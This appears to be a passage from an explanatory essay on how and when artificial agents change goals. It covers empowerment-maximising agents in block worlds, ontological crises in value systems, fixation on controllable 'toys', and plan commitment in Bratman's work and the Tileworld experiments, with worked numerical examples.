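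None of the members aimed to form two streams. The researchers contrast this result with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents kept as many different future views as possible and flew together in the same direction. The researchers attribute part of the difference to what the agents could sense. A member's direction can therefore depend on its neighbours and sensors even when it always seeks to keep its options open.

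### A world that the agent rebuilds

An agent can also make a goal obsolete by achieving it. In another experiment in the block world, a stream of lava, deadly to touch, separated the climbing agent from most of the world. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed. It chose only one action at a time, but it still got across because each step gave it more places to reach. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* notes that an observer might think the agent had set out to reach the other side.

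Nearly all the agents built a bridge immediately, but their behaviour varied much more afterwards. The researchers suggest this was because the bridge increased empowerment far more than the staircases and holes that followed. If so, small differences in the agents' estimates could change how they ranked the later options, but not their choice to build the bridge first.

Those differences arise from random sampling. With 12 possible actions, there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, and the agent tries 1,000 of them for each option. In a third experiment, lava spread from one corner of the world. At first, every option scored an estimated 55 to 65 reachable places, a difference of at most 0.24 bits. The researchers note that sampling could easily change their order.

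By the end of one run, the agent had built an island in the lava. In another it had dug tunnels, and in a third it had stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. Every run had the same starting world, body and measure, so an agent's goals can differ even when nobody has changed its environment.

### When the old goal no longer means anything

An agent sometimes replaces the concepts in its model as well as the facts. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. A chemist who wanted to collect phlogiston would have needed a new goal once chemists concluded it did not exist.

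In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc studied what happens to an artificial agent's goals when its model of the world changes. An agent's ontology is the set of states or objects that its model contains. If the agent adopts a new ontology, a utility function written for the old one may no longer be defined, in which case the agent cannot plan until it has a replacement. One of his solutions is to match new states to old ones so that the two models predict similar results from the same actions. The agent can then give each new state the utility of the old states it matches. De Blanc tried this on small examples and did not claim to have a general solution.

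An agent that maximises empowerment can recalculate the measure in its new ontology, so its objective remains defined. Its goals may still move. Suppose the agent in the two rooms discovers that each cell in the right-hand room has four distinct quarters, and that it can choose which quarter to end in. Its three-step empowerment changes as follows:

| Position | Outcomes in the old model | Outcomes in the new model |
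|---|---|---|
| Door | 15, or 3.91 bits | 36, or 5.17 bits |
| First cell inside the right-hand room | 14, or 3.81 bits | 41, or 5.36 bits |

An agent that uses de Blanc's method to translate its old goal into the new model will stay at the door. If it instead recalculates the measure and works out its goal again from its objective, it will move into the right-hand room. This changes the goal but preserves the reason the agent had for the old one. Neither method is right in every case. Keeping the old goal may be better if other agents expect to meet this one at the door.

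### Fixation on one toy

Goals can also be too stable. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that gets stuck on an object it can easily control, such as a switch with many settings, and calls this "camping on a toy". The 64-colour panel in an earlier example could have this effect because it provides 6 bits of empowerment for as long as the agent stays beside it.

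Belikov believes that this problem affects every reward based on information and probably can't be solved by changing the agent alone. This seems too strong, because a reward for learning the panel's rules would fade once the agent knew them. Belikov's own example is a die, which gives new information with each roll however well the agent understands dice. His claim is more convincing for rewards that do not fade with practice, such as empowerment or a reward for learning the result of each roll.

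His proposal is to give the agent a limited supply of energy. Every action uses some energy, and food restores it. When energy e is low, an intended action a becomes weaker and noisier:

effective action = m(e)a + σ(e)ε,

where m is the strength of the action, σ is the amount of noise and ε is a random number.

To see how strong the effect might be, let e run from 0 to 1, with m(e) = e and σ(e) = −ln e, which are close to the forms Belikov suggests. If the intended actions have a variance of 1 and the sensor adds noise with a variance of 0.01, each action carries at most 3.33 bits at full energy, 2.65 bits at 90%, and 0.30 bits at 50%. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to leave the toy and eat before its energy runs low.

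The agent may then go straight back to the toy. Belikov expects a cycle of finding food, playing and returning to base, which would interrupt the fixation without ending it. If the food is next to the toy, the agent hardly has to leave. An agent with a short horizon might also stay too long, because the first few steps towards distant food use energy and bring no benefit.

Belikov suggests that other agents could help by disturbing the toy or competing for it, though he acknowledges this may fail if they behave predictably or if each agent keeps its own toy. He has not yet reported results, but he plans to test his proposal in a world of predators and prey, with versions that include a controllable toy and a source of noise. He would measure the time spent on toys, how much of the world the agent covers, and how low its energy falls before it starts moving towards prey. He also plans to switch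 off the effect of energy on actions, since an agent might follow prey for other reasons.

### Why a limited agent might stick to its plans

An agent could recalculate its goals at every step, but this takes time. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that agents with limited time and knowledge should resist reconsidering their plans. Once an agent plans to go to the door, it no longer has to compare the door with every other cell at each step and can work out how to get there. Other plans and other people can also depend on that plan, and would have to adjust if the agent changed its mind.

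Bratman judged habits of reconsidering by how well they work over time. A good habit will sometimes keep an agent on a plan that it would have abandoned if it had stopped to think. Staying on the plan can be rational even when a better one is available, because the agent does not know about the better plan until it reconsiders, and usually it would find nothing. This defense is weaker once the agent has seen clear evidence that its plan will fail, and Bratman did not argue that it should then continue.

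Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this idea into a design for artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). The agent normally ignores options that conflict with its existing plans, but a separate, quick check flags options that may be important enough to justify reconsidering. The designer can make the agent more cautious by making this check more sensitive, or more committed to its plans by making it less sensitive.

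### Committed and cautious agents in Tileworld

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid with obstacles where holes appear and disappear at random. The agent scored points by reaching a hole before it disappeared. A "bold" agent was fully committed and finished each plan before making another, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered after every step. They varied how long planning took and how quickly the world changed relative to the agent's speed.

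Committed agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed rapidly and planning was quick, because they could abandon a hole that had disappeared or switch to a new one. Commitment became more advantageous as planning took longer.

A simpler model shows why both speeds matter. Suppose that the agent's current target is always ten moves away when it appears, and each move takes one unit of time. When one hole disappears, another replaces it. The committed agent plans once per trip, and the cautious agent plans before every move and notices immediately if its target has gone. A third agent plans once but makes a new plan if its target disappears. The number of holes each reaches per 100 units of time is:

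| Planning time | Agent | Holes never disappear | Holes last 10 units on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | Committed | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 units | Cautious | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 units | Replans if the target disappears | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 unit | Committed | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 unit | Cautious | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 unit | Replans if the target disappears | 9.1 | 5.0 |

The third agent does at least as well as the others in every case if checking its target takes no time. Kinny and Georgeff also found that agents benefited from responding to particular events, such as their target disappearing.

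The agents in Tileworld had an assigned task, and their scores showed which habit was better. They could also easily tell when to give up on a goal, because a hole either existed or did not. For an agent that maximises empowerment, a goal may become slightly less valuable, with no clear moment to reconsider it. The finding that deliberation can take more time than it is worth should carry over to such an agent, but the best rate of reconsidering may not.

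### When a change of goal is a mistake

Whether an agent should change its goal depends on what has changed. An agent that learns the doorway it is walking towards has been bricked up should turn back. Switching goals is a mistake if the agent's estimates have shifted only by chance and the new goal is no better. A single switch between equally good places does no harm, but an agent that repeatedly turns round halfway may reach neither.

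One practical rule is to compare the old and new goals using the best model available, and switch only if the new goal is better by some margin. The margin should cover the effort of switching and the likely error in the scores. A margin of 0.25 bits would have ruled out switching between the similar options in the third block-world experiment, but would still allow an agent to leave the centre of a room for the door, where it gains 0.45 bits. An agent with this margin would also ignore a 4% chance that the directions in a room are rotated, which reduces its control by 0.24 bits, so whoever sets the margin has to decide how much error to tolerate.

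Under this rule, fixation does not count as a mistake. The agent beside the colour panel is doing well by its own measure, and there may be no other goal that scores higher. To criticise it, an observer needs another standard, such as how well prepared the agent is for a later task.

The most direct test would be to change the environment during a run in a way the agent's model does not predict, and the existing experiments have not done this. Anthony gave the agent on the wall the correct probabilities before it moved. The agents in the block world kept the same body, and the pendulum agents kept the same strength. The spreading lava comes closest to a change during a run, but the agent's model already predicted how the lava would move.

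A better experiment would let an agent settle on a goal, change its environment without warning, and measure how long it took to find a new goal. Reversing the change would then show whether the old goal returned. Researchers could repeat the experiment with different limits on memory and planning, and with an otherwise identical agent without those limits. Tighter limits might make goals less stable if the agent kept different plans each time it searched, or more stable because it would have fewer alternatives to consider.
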